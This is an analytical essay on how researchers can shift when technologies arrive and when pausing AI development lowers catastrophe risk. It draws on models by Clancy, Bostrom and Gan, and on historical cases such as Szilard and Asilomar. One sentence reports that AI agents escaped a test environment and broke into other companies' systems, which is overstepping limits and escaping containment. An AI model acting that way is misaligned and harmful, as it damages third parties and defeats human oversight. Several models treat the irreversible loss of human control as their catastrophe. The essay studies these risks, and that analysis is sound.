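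The result holds only if every influence on risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on their own schedule while technology accelerates. The hazard at time t is (1 + t)^k divided by (1 + t)^2, where k sets how fast the danger from technology grows. If k is 0.5, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If faster technology raises k to 1 or more, the total hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival falls to zero. Speeding up AI while laws and safety research keep their old pace might be closer to this case than to the main model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves say that promoting vaccines and discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down research as a whole.

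Step risk weakens the result further. If each dangerous experiment carries a fixed risk, doing all of them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while stopping forever would avoid the later ones. If doing many experiments at once is disproportionately risky, going faster raises the total. In that case, according to a passage from the revised paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, there may be a limited speed that minimises risk, though it is still above zero if there is any state risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), the revised version, describes the safest growth rate in its abstract as "typically positive and may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanently stopping all technology, but a much weaker one against slowing a single technology that is moving unusually fast, since it may already be moving faster than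 the safest speed.

The model also depends on a planner who acts for everyone. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, objected that even rich countries may spend on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. In that case, growth alone would not bring safety. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of the 2020 version, adds that little empirical evidence supports the equation linking spending to risk, although the results depend heavily on it. The newer version uses a different equation, which is also an assumption.

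### Pausing science for a year

Clancy compares the benefits of faster science with one danger, engineered viruses. In his model, a one-year pause in science leaves people's incomes and health a year behind where they would have been. It also delays by a year the start of what he calls the "time of perils", when new knowledge makes these viruses much easier to create. He estimates that an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year, so the pause would give up large benefits.

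Clancy finds that, leaving aside the risk that civilisation ends, faster science is worthwhile if the new dangers raise yearly mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points. That is about 12 million additional deaths a year in today's population. He compares this threshold with forecasts from a tournament in which 170 people debated long-term risks. About half were experts in the relevant fields, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a good record of predicting short-term events.

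The superforecasters' median estimate was a 4 percent chance that, by 2100, an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 percent of humanity within five years. The experts' median was about 10 percent. Even if such an outbreak killed a tenth of humanity, the experts' figure would imply expected deaths averaging about 0.013 percent of humanity a year, less than a tenth of the threshold. Clancy's estimates, which allow for the danger to rise over time, are also well below it.

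Including extinction risk can change the result. Clancy calculates that the experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. In one version of his model, using the experts' figures, he would not want to speed up science if the long-term future is worth more than 100 years of current social welfare. If that threshold is inversely proportional to the risk, it would be about 14,000 years using the superforecasters' figures.

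The choice of discount rate also matters here. If welfare stays at today's level forever, the future is worth 50 years of current welfare at a 2 percent discount rate, and 200 years at 0.5 percent. On the experts' forecasts, that difference alone could decide whether to speed up science. Bostrom's undiscounted future of a billion years is far above both thresholds, so on his assumptions even the superforecasters' tiny risk would favour a pause. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates, but nobody can yet check the tournament's forecasts for 2100 to see which group is right.

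A pause might also come too late. If scientists have already published the information an attacker would need, and AI will soon make it easier to use, pausing science gives up a year of benefits without postponing the danger.

A pause that postpones a danger may not reduce it. If the same science eventually provides the defence, a one-year pause makes the dangerous period start and end a year later, but the period lasts just as long. If the defence comes from work that continues during the pause, such as AI research outside universities, people are exposed to the danger for one year less.

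## How researchers can change the date, and by how much

Hardly anyone can pause science for a year, but a researcher who wants to speed up or delay a technology can take or refuse a job, choose a topic, publish or withhold a result, build tools for others, advise funders, or persuade colleagues to hold back together. How much any of these changes the arrival date depends mostly on what other people would otherwise have done.

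### One discovery, or one year of work

A discoverer can change the date of a discovery by at most their lead over the next person who would have made it. Suppose one team will get a result in March and a second, independent team will get it in September. If the first team drops the project, the result comes six months later. A technology that needs the result may be delayed by less than six months, or not at all if it is also waiting for a machine that takes another year to build.

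Most research is a steady accumulation of small results, so its effect on the date has to be estimated differently. The figures below are simple arithmetic and do not come from any study. Suppose a technology arrives once a field has done a fixed amount of work, and the field has 1,000 equally productive researchers. One more researcher for a year adds a thousandth of the field's yearly work, so the technology arrives about nine hours sooner. If output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, for instance because they duplicate each other's work, the gain is about four hours. In general, if output is proportional to N^a, where N is the number of researchers, an extra researcher-year brings the date forward by about a/N years.

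| Researchers in the field | Output proportional to numbers | Output grows with the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 100 | 3.7 days | 1.8 days |
| 1,000 | 9 hours | 4 hours |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 26 minutes |

A forty-year career in a field of 1,000 people brings the technology forward by about two weeks, or one week on the square-root assumption. The effect is smaller if the field is growing. If output is proportional to the number of researchers and the field has 10,000 of them by the time the technology arrives, a year of work by one researcher today would bring it forward by only 53 minutes, because the larger field could do the same work in that time.

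These estimates leave out a lot. Some researchers are many times as productive as their colleagues, and some results speed up everyone else's work. But an extra person adds little to a field that is short of equipment, and often somebody else would have taken the job. Counting people is also becoming a poor way to measure the size of some fields, because AI models do part of the work. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's models already write most of the code the company adds to its own software.

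### How far behind is the next team?

The protein database discussed earlier, the Protein Data Bank, is an archive that usually keeps a newly deposited structure hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this hidden period to find races. They counted a race when a second team had deposited the same protein, or a very similar one, before the first team's structure became public. Between 1999 and 2017 they found 1,611 races involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 percent. (Clancy's figure of 2.9 percent comes from a 2020 draft of the same study.)

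In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, released the structure of an enzyme complex in June 2013. A team at Leiden University had collected its data seven months before Irvine did, but it deposited its structure a week after Irvine and released it two months after Irvine. If Irvine had abandoned the project, the structure would probably have been public by August.

Two months may not be a typical lead, because the sample excludes long ones. The losing team must have finished before the archive published the winner's structure, and the archive publishes even abandoned structures after a year, so no lead in the sample can be much longer than that. Hill and Stein also left out races in which the teams finished less than two weeks apart. In the other 95 percent of projects, no rival was about to finish, and the next team could have been years away.

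Scientists seem to overestimate how close their rivals are. The 822 structural biologists who answered Hill and Stein's survey put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, but the estimate from the archive's records is about 3 percent. Only 9 percent of the scientists contacted replied, and the most worried may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a biologist who thinks someone else is about to publish the same result is probably wrong, and may underestimate how much dropping the project would delay it.

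Replacing another team also takes a team away from other work. Some teams in the data learned that they had lost after running their experiments but before finishing the structure. They took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams that had already deposited when they lost. They used the time to solve additional structures and study what the protein does, often building on the winner's result. Without the winner, they would have had to finish the original structure first, so the follow-up work would probably have come later.

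A team that withdraws from a race might also change how fast its rivals work. In a companion study, Hill and Stein found that competition leads scientists to rush and do poorer work. With less competition, the rivals may therefore finish later but perhaps produce a better result.

The management scholar Michaël Bikard searched for simultaneous discoveries across the life sciences, assuming that two papers share the credit for a discovery if later authors regularly cite them side by side. He released a list of 10,927 such pairs in *Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020). In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he explains that users can decide how alike two papers must be to count as twins, based on their wording, how often others cite them together, how many months apart they appeared and whether a journal printed them back to back.

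He found about one pair for every 2,700 of the 29.3 million papers in the database. Clancy warns against treating this as the rate of simultaneous discovery, because the method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three later papers cite both. The list also leaves out anyone who gave up after being beaten. Like the protein races, it is better evidence that close rivals exist than of how much later a discovery would have come without either of them.

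The lead is therefore likely to be months for a result that several teams are chasing. For an obscure result it may be decades, since Clancy's rate of 2 to 3 percent a year implies an average wait of 33 to 50 years. But even a lead of decades on an obscure result usually has little effect on when a major technology arrives, because a major technology rarely depends on one obscure result.

### Refusing a job or changing topic

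In late 1944 the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, after concluding that Germany would not build one. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and there is no sign that his departure delayed the first test in July 1945.

When somebody turns down a job, the employer usually hires the next candidate. If that candidate is 90 percent as productive, the project loses a tenth of a researcher's work, which delays a field of 1,000 people by less than an hour a year. But the candidate may have left another job in the same field, which somebody else then has to fill. The delay is about nine hours a year if the field ends up with one person fewer, and almost nothing if a newcomer fills the last vacancy.

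Changing topic can have a much larger effect, because fields differ greatly in size. A researcher who spends a year in a field of 10 people instead of one of 1,000 delays the large field by about nine hours and speeds up the small one by about five weeks. So someone who wants a defence to arrive before a danger can usually do more by working on a neglected defence than by staying out of the crowded field that could produce the danger. The advantage is smaller if the defence is neglected for a good reason, for instance because nobody can make progress until better instruments exist.

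### Publishing or withholding a result

Publishing a result saves other people the time they would have needed to get it themselves, and can stop them from repeating work. The US patent office used to keep applications secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. In 2000 it began publishing most of them after 18 months. A study by Lück and colleagues, which Clancy describes, found that the change led to 5 to 15 percent fewer applications that overlapped with earlier, pending ones. Most of the overlap remained, perhaps because inventors don't read much of what the office publishes.

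Withholding a result delays only people who don't have it and can't soon get it. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to withhold results on nuclear fission. Chemists in Berlin had split uranium in late 1938, but it was unclear whether a splitting atom releases enough neutrons to split others and start a chain reaction. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, asking him not to publish if he found such neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, both at Columbia University, detected them in March and asked an American journal to hold their papers back. Joliot's group published the same finding that month and declined to join the agreement to withhold results, so the Columbia papers appeared in April.

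By the end of April, two groups of German scientists had written to their government about the possible uses of uranium. The French papers probably helped prompt them, but secrecy would not have delayed them much. Physicists in Paris, New York and Leningrad all measured the neutrons that spring, and the Germans could have done so too.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi's group had found that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Szilard persuaded a reluctant Fermi not to publish the finding. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee through which American journals held back papers on fission. One withheld paper, by Louis Turner, suggested that uranium in a reactor could turn into a new element that might itself undergo fission. In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had a similar idea within about two months.

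The graphite result may have mattered more. In early 1941 Walther Bothe in Heidelberg found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor, probably because his sample was impure. The German programme relied on heavy water from Norway instead, and Allied sabotage and bombing later cut off the supply. The physicist Hans Bethe thought Bothe's error was a major setback for the Germans. If so, publishing Fermi's figure might have corrected it, and Szilard's secrecy could have delayed a German reactor by a year or more.

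The historian Mark Walker disputes the importance of the error. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities were to blame, and the army chose heavy water because very pure graphite seemed too expensive. In 1942 the German authorities also decided against a full-scale bomb project because they did not expect a bomb in time to affect the war. On this account, secrecy may have delayed a reactor a little but had almost no effect on the date of a German bomb, which depended on money and industry. This account seems more likely to be right about the bomb, though nobody can know what the Germans would have done with a working reactor in 1942.

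Secrecy can also reveal the work it is meant to hide. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge him to start a Soviet programme.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom expected more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, because more people could use existing systems. In the long term, he thought that sharing code and scientific results would probably make advanced AI arrive sooner. His main worry was that openness would shrink the leading developer's lead over its rivals. Suppose a safety measure takes six months to adopt, and the leader is 12 months ahead when everyone keeps secrets but three months ahead when everyone publishes. The leader could adopt the measure and stay ahead only if everyone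 kept secrets.

Openness about safety methods and about developers' goals seemed good to Bostrom from both a person-affecting and an impersonal point of view. So a researcher can publish some work and withhold the rest. But safety can be hard to separate from capability in practice, as a dispute over learning from human feedback shows.

### Tools and methods that others use

Building a tool can bring a technology closer than working on it directly would, because the tool speeds up other people's work. If a program saves each of 1,000 researchers 1 percent of their time, it adds as much work as ten extra researchers, and each year of use brings the technology about 3.7 days closer. But if somebody else would have written a similar program two years later, the builder brings the technology only about a week closer. The gain is also limited to the step that the tool improves. Halving the time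 for a step that takes up a tenth of a project shortens the project by only 5 percent.

People who build research tools often cannot control which technologies those tools bring forward. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven protein structures and grew to more than 150,000. Google DeepMind later used the archive to train AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes in minutes. The archive's founders could hardly have planned for that use.

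Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to early 2021. In RLHF, people judge an AI system's outputs, and developers use those judgments to train the system to produce outputs people consider good. Christiano meant it as a basis for harder safety research, but it also made language models more useful, and critics said it had sped up the development of dangerous AI.

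In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was doing it, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3 percent of three and a half years is about four days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten, which would mean that most AI researchers have moved the date by hours.

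Christiano thought his effect was small mainly because other people would have developed RLHF or something nearly as good, such as training on examples of good conversations. He also expected part of any delay to be made up later. He argued that if companies had underestimated language models for longer, they would have increased their spending more abruptly once they realized their mistake.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He credited RLHF with most of the success of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and estimated that ChatGPT had led to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. Yearly investment was $200 billion to $500 billion on his broad definition, so this was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano was willing to accept that percentage, and estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks.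 Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into advanced AI and that ChatGPT might have set off a race between Google and Microsoft.

They disagreed most about replacement. Habryka pointed out that only OpenAI and Anthropic had RLHF teams, and that those teams shared many people. Christiano replied that language models were already much better than the public realised, and that people would have found out by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement, withholding ChatGPT could have caused a delay of at most roughly 15 weeks, so Habryka's range is close to the maximum. The delay could have been longer if OpenAI had released GPT-4 only to programmers, or if GPT-4 had caused less excitement.

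All of these figures are estimates. Those of one to 16 weeks are for the release of a whole product, which depended on many people besides Christiano, so they are consistent with his guess of a few days for his own work.

### Advising funders

A researcher who advises funders can add more work to a field than one person could do. Suppose the researcher persuades a foundation to spend $10 million on a field of 1,000 people, and each extra person costs $200,000 a year. The money pays for 50 researcher-years, enough to bring the technology forward by about 18 days. If another funder would have paid for 80 percent of that work anyway, the adviser's effect falls to less than four days.

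Research funding may also raise scientists' pay instead of their number, since training new scientists takes years. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that a large share of US government research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending produces could be 30 to 50 percent too high.

While he was asking physicists for secrecy, Szilard also tried to bring an American bomb forward. In August 1939 he helped write a letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Roosevelt set up a committee, but its first grant was only $6,000, and American work stayed small until 1941, when a British report concluded that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in time to affect the war. The letter probably got the American government interested earlier, but it probably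 did not bring the bomb forward by anything close to the two years between the letter and the British report.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Collective restraint can have a much larger effect than individual refusal, because the people who might have replaced each other all stop together. The best-known example concerns recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off experiments that gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or that gave them DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. They wanted the halt to last only until scientists had assessed the hazards, and they called for an international meeting.

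About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. Riskier experiments would need better containment and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would remain off limits. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded. It relaxed most of the rules over the next few years as the feared accidents did not happen.

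Berg later said that scientists everywhere had observed the pause. The restriction was small, since it covered a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and only a few laboratories could have done them. Control over shared materials also helped. Stanley Cohen, who had signed the letter, supplied other laboratories with a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, and asked them to promise not to use it for the hazardous experiments.

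The pause delayed the deferred experiments by at least seven months, but it is much less clear that it delayed the first useful products. In 1978 two teams were trying to make human insulin in bacteria. One, at Harvard, wanted to use a natural human gene, for which the American rules required the strictest containment, so it took its work to a British government laboratory at Porton Down. The experiment failed there because of contamination. The company Genentech and its partners built the gene chemically instead, which the rules did not restrict, and announced that September that they had made human insulin. The rules delayed the Harvard team, but diabetics may have got human insulin no later than they would have without them.

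### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures the next day. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

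The signatories therefore asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Limiting the request in this way helped attract signatures from people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

The employees had little reason to stop work on their own, because doing so would have delayed AI only slightly. According to a count that Zvi quotes, the signatories were 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind, or about 4 percent of the three combined. If they had all stopped for a year, nobody had replaced them and output were proportional to the number of staff, AI would have arrived about two weeks later. Many signatories are senior, so the loss of output would probably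 be larger than this, but their employers would also replace them. An agreement that halved the speed of every leading company for a year would delay AI by six months.

Such an agreement needs a way to check that everyone is complying. Otherwise a company that slows down may just fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both would be better off if they both cooperated. An AI company that waits could lose a large part of its business, whereas a biologist who waited at Asilomar risked losing a publication.

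Nate Soares criticised the statement for playing down the danger. He welcomed the signatories' admission that society may need more time, but thought that mentioning security measures and oversight made the problem sound more manageable than it is. Zvi agreed that the wording was soft, and thought it had to be to get so many signatures. The ambiguity may cause trouble later, because people who want to keep an option available can still disagree about when to use it.

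Company leaders were already becoming more willing to discuss the pace of development when the statement came out. Earlier in July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause some training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. The statement's influence is therefore hard to separate from the incident's.

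In September, the legislators who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws argued in a letter to the companies (New York State Assembly, 2026) that coordinated efforts to pace AI are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and called on the companies to work together. The employees had asked the federal government to help because the companies could not easily act alone. Geoff Penington, a signatory from OpenAI, also warned that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust problems, so companies willing to do what the legislators asked might first need the government's permission.

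## When a small change in timing matters most

Most researchers can move a technology's arrival by only hours or weeks. How much that matters depends on what else is about to happen. A one-month shift can change which of two technologies comes first, but only if they would have arrived close together. The same shift can also matter more at one stage of a project than at another, because safety research goes faster then or because waiting is more dangerous.

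### Two technologies with close dates

Suppose a weapon and a defence against it are both on the way, and a lot depends on which comes first. If the defence were certain to come two years before the weapon, delaying it by a month wouldn't change the order. When the dates are uncertain, a month's delay always matters a little, because without it the defence might have come less than a month before the weapon.

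Bringing the defence forward by a short time d changes whether it arrives before the weapon only if it would otherwise have arrived less than d after the weapon. The chance of that is about d × f(0), where f is the probability density of the weapon's arrival date minus the defence's.

The table shows by how many percentage points a one-month shift changes the chance that the defence comes first, if the gap is normally distributed. These figures are simple arithmetic and do not come from any study.

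| Expected gap | Standard deviation 1 year | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 3 years | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| 10 years | Almost 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

If the gap between the two dates has a standard deviation of five years, a one-month change in timing matters about seven times as much when the expected gap is zero as when it is ten years. More uncertainty makes that month matter less when the expected gap is zero, but more when it is large.

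An increase of 0.66 percentage points in the chance that the defence comes first could be very valuable if the order matters enough. If having the defence first would save a million lives, developing it a month sooner would save about 6,600 lives in expectation. How much one researcher can contribute depends heavily on the size of the field. In a field of ten people, a year of one person's work brings the defence forward by about five weeks, which raises the chance that it comes first by 0.8 percentage points. In a field of 1,000, it brings the defence forward by about nine hours, which raises that chance by roughly 1 in 12,500.

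The calculation assumes that only one of the technologies shifts, since moving both by a month leaves the gap unchanged. It also assumes that developing the defence first is enough. If the defence takes two years to distribute, the calculation should use the chance that the gap is close to two years, rather than close to zero.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* applies similar reasoning to brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run a working copy on a computer. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to part of the book, lists three reasons to hope that emulations would be safer than AI designed from scratch: people might understand emulations' abilities better, emulations might inherit human values, and the transition might be slower. Bostrom doubts all three, because nobody knows how modified emulations would behave, human values are not always kind, and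 it isn't clear why the transition would be slower.

If emulations came first, the world might still go through a second transition, to AI. This second transition might be easier to control, since emulations would already be fast and numerous. Bostrom thinks emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but he is unsure whether it lowers the total risk of both. He also worries that work on emulation could produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows parts of the brain's design without copying any particular person.

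One of Bostrom's conditions for promoting emulation is that it and AI would arrive at about the same time. Their arrival times don't look close now. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, while a human brain has about 86 billion. Suppose emulation is expected 30 years after AI, with a standard deviation of 15 years. Bringing emulation forward by a year would then raise the chance that it comes first by only 0.36 percentage points. If the same work also brought neuromorphic AI forward by more than a year, it would make AI more likely to come first, which is the opposite of what supporters of emulation want.

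### A pause once the system exists

A month can also matter because safety research is unusually productive during it. The simpler models discussed earlier assume that research lowers the risk from superintelligence at a steady rate. Bostrom drops this assumption in a multiphase model, which separates the wait until somebody could deploy advanced AI from any deliberate pause afterward.

Before the system exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and hope their methods will carry over to it. Once it exists, they can run it under controlled conditions, look for ways it fails, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall", a short period of very fast progress. Progress then slows because researchers solve the easiest problems first.

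Bostrom works through eight scenarios. In each, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year during the first 0.3 years of a pause, then 25 percent a year for one year, 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The scenarios differ in how long the world waits for the system to exist (0, 5, 10 or 20 years) and in whether the risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year during that wait.

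At these rates, the first 3.6 months of the pause remove 30 percent of the remaining risk. Research done before the system exists removes 5 percent a year, so it would take seven years to do the same. A few months can therefore reduce risk far more at the start of the pause than at any earlier time.

The best pauses in the four scenarios with the 5 percent rate are below. The initial risk is the chance of catastrophe if the launch happened today.

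| Wait until the system exists | Risk 5% | Risk 20% | Risk 50% | Risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 years | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 years | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

The same few numbers keep appearing because they are the times at which Bostrom assumes progress slows. Across the eight scenarios and seven levels of risk he considers, a pause is best in 44 cases, and in 32 of them it ends at exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. The model supports pausing for as long as safety research is going unusually well. It does not show how long that would be, because Bostrom chose the rates and durations to illustrate the idea.

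### Speeding up in order to pause

Bostrom also lets the decision-maker shorten the wait for the system. The best launch date is then often earlier than the default. For example, if the initial risk is 50 percent and the system would otherwise exist in ten years, the best plan is to build it immediately if possible, pause for 1.3 years and then launch.

This plan is less safe, with a risk at launch of about 26 percent, compared with 16 percent if people wait the full ten years and then pause for 1.3 years. It still ranks higher because Bostrom counts the deaths during those ten years, discounts the future at 3 percent a year and assumes that life would be better after a successful launch. Someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction would reject it unless the other dangers during those ten years were large.

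A second reason for speeding up does not depend on those values. Suppose the launch will happen in exactly ten years whatever anyone does. If the system also takes ten years to build, research lowers the risk from 50 to 30 percent. If it takes 8.7 years, leaving 1.3 years for a pause, the risk falls to 17 percent, because more of the research happens while the real system is available.

Building the system sooner helps only if the time saved is added to the pause. If developers launch as soon as they can, building it 1.3 years sooner raises the risk at launch from 30 to 32 percent. So "build it sooner, then pause" is a good plan only for someone with good reason to expect the pause. A researcher who can speed up the work but has no say over the launch should be much more doubtful about the plan.

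Bostrom expects the pause to be easier to change than the date when the system first exists. Technical difficulty and competition largely determine that date, while company leaders or governments might decide on the pause. He also thinks a small change to the length of the pause probably matters more than an equal change to that date. This follows from his assumed rates if the change comes in the first months of the pause, but not if the pause has already lasted seven years, when the risk is falling by only 2 percent a year.

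Learning about the risk during the pause can matter as much as reducing it. In another version of the model, nobody knows how risky the system is, and seven possible starting levels, from 1 to 99 percent, are equally likely. Researchers run a test each time they have lowered the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At the first test, about ten weeks into the pause, the average risk is 40 percent. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers this average to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The last few days before a test result are therefore a bad time to launch, if the people in charge would act on a failure.

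As in the simpler models, the best pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. In the scenario where the system already exists, with the 5 percent rate, the best pause at an initial risk of 50 percent would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years if the death rate fell to the level Bostrom expects after a successful launch. In the same scenario, if weaker AI systems doubled the death rate, for instance by helping people make weapons, the best pause at an initial risk of 80 percent would fall from 6.3 to 2.6 years.

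### When waiting is dangerous

Many supporters of slowing down AI think restraint matters most late in development. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser civilisation would restrain AI development a good deal, especially as systems approach transformative power. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that a pause at that stage can come too late, because a powerful system may be dangerous even while nobody is improving it.

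Gan models the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that beats top human experts at almost all mental work. At full speed this takes 18 months. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard rate at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S).

As in the models of AI development discussed earlier, only the state hazard continues during a pause. The stock of safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows with research. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves both hazards from then on, including those from later and stronger systems. If 5 percent of computing power goes to safety research, S grows by 0.086 a month, and each month's growth cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

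These numbers rest on judgment, not measurement. The 18 months and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) calls its proposals tentative. The group also judged that a system of outside safety assessments would lower the 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause at the start and sets the productivity of safety research so that the pause has this effect. The model can therefore show what these judgments, if right, imply about when to pause, but it can't provide evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk.

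To find the value of a short pause, Gan compares the danger it prevents with the danger it adds. Let A be the total hazard still to come, m the amount by which S grows in a month, and w the monthly hazard of standing still. A month's pause then lowers total hazard by about

mA − w.

The trade-off is similar to the one in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, but here both sides change during development. At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, and w is only 0.002. Pausing lowers total hazard by about 0.117 per month at the margin, and a full month's pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to about 72 percent.

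The first row below comes from Gan. The others apply the same formulas to later dates.

| Month when the pause starts | Later hazard prevented (mA) | Hazard while waiting (w) | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The best time to pause is at the start, even though three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. Knowledge gained in the first month protects people during the last three months just as well as knowledge gained in month 15, and it protects them in between. Waiting is also much safer while the systems are still weak. From month 15.9 on, a pause with the usual amount of safety research makes a catastrophe more likely. Moving computing power from capability research to safety research keeps pauses useful until month 16.7.

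Gan also assumes that danger is concentrated at the end and split equally between state and step hazard. If most of the danger came from taking steps, waiting with a powerful system would be safer and late pauses would look better.

Gan notes that other forecasters put the risk much lower than 75 percent. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and research were equally productive, a month's pause at the start would lower it only to about 9.2 percent. The best date would not change, because all the hazards would shrink by the same proportion.

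### Early or late?

Bostrom and Gan seem to give opposite advice mostly because they make different assumptions about research. In Bostrom's model, researchers learn much faster once they have the real system. In Gan's main scenario, a month of research is equally productive at any time, and old knowledge remains useful. Bostrom also assumes in his main multiphase model that the finished system is harmless until launch, while Gan accounts for the danger of having it around.

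Gan tests this by changing the assumptions about research. In each case developers pause for 12 months and move their capability research to safety.

- If research is equally productive throughout and knowledge keeps its value, it is best to pause immediately. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 15 percent.
- If research becomes three times as productive by the end, it is still best to pause immediately.
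- If research stays equally productive but half of the knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best date is month 2.1. This is better than an immediate pause by only 0.03 percentage points.
- If both changes apply, the best date is month 9.2. The chance of catastrophe falls to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

Choosing the best month therefore gains about 3 points in the last case, while pausing immediately instead of not at all gains 45. On these figures, people who can arrange a pause now should not give it up for a slightly better one later that may not happen. Waiting could gain more if the real system made research ten or twenty times as productive, as happens for a few months in Bostrom's scenarios.

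In the model, a pause can help even if safety research achieves nothing. Computing power keeps growing while developers wait, so they later spend less time at each dangerous level. If the research is useless, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This assumes that moving twice as fast doubles the step hazard per month. If sudden jumps are disproportionately dangerous, a common worry about pauses, faster progress after the pause could increase the risk instead.

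### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

A government might want to promise both that the risk will never exceed a certain level and that its companies won't fall behind a foreign rival. Gan asks whether it can keep both promises. In the scenario, the combined hazard from the three leading companies may not exceed about 0.049 a month, and no stage of development may come more than 12 months late.

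Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final system is about 57 times the limit. Reducing it to the limit takes 5.8 halvings. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. Development usually takes 18 months and may be extended by up to 12, for a maximum of 30.

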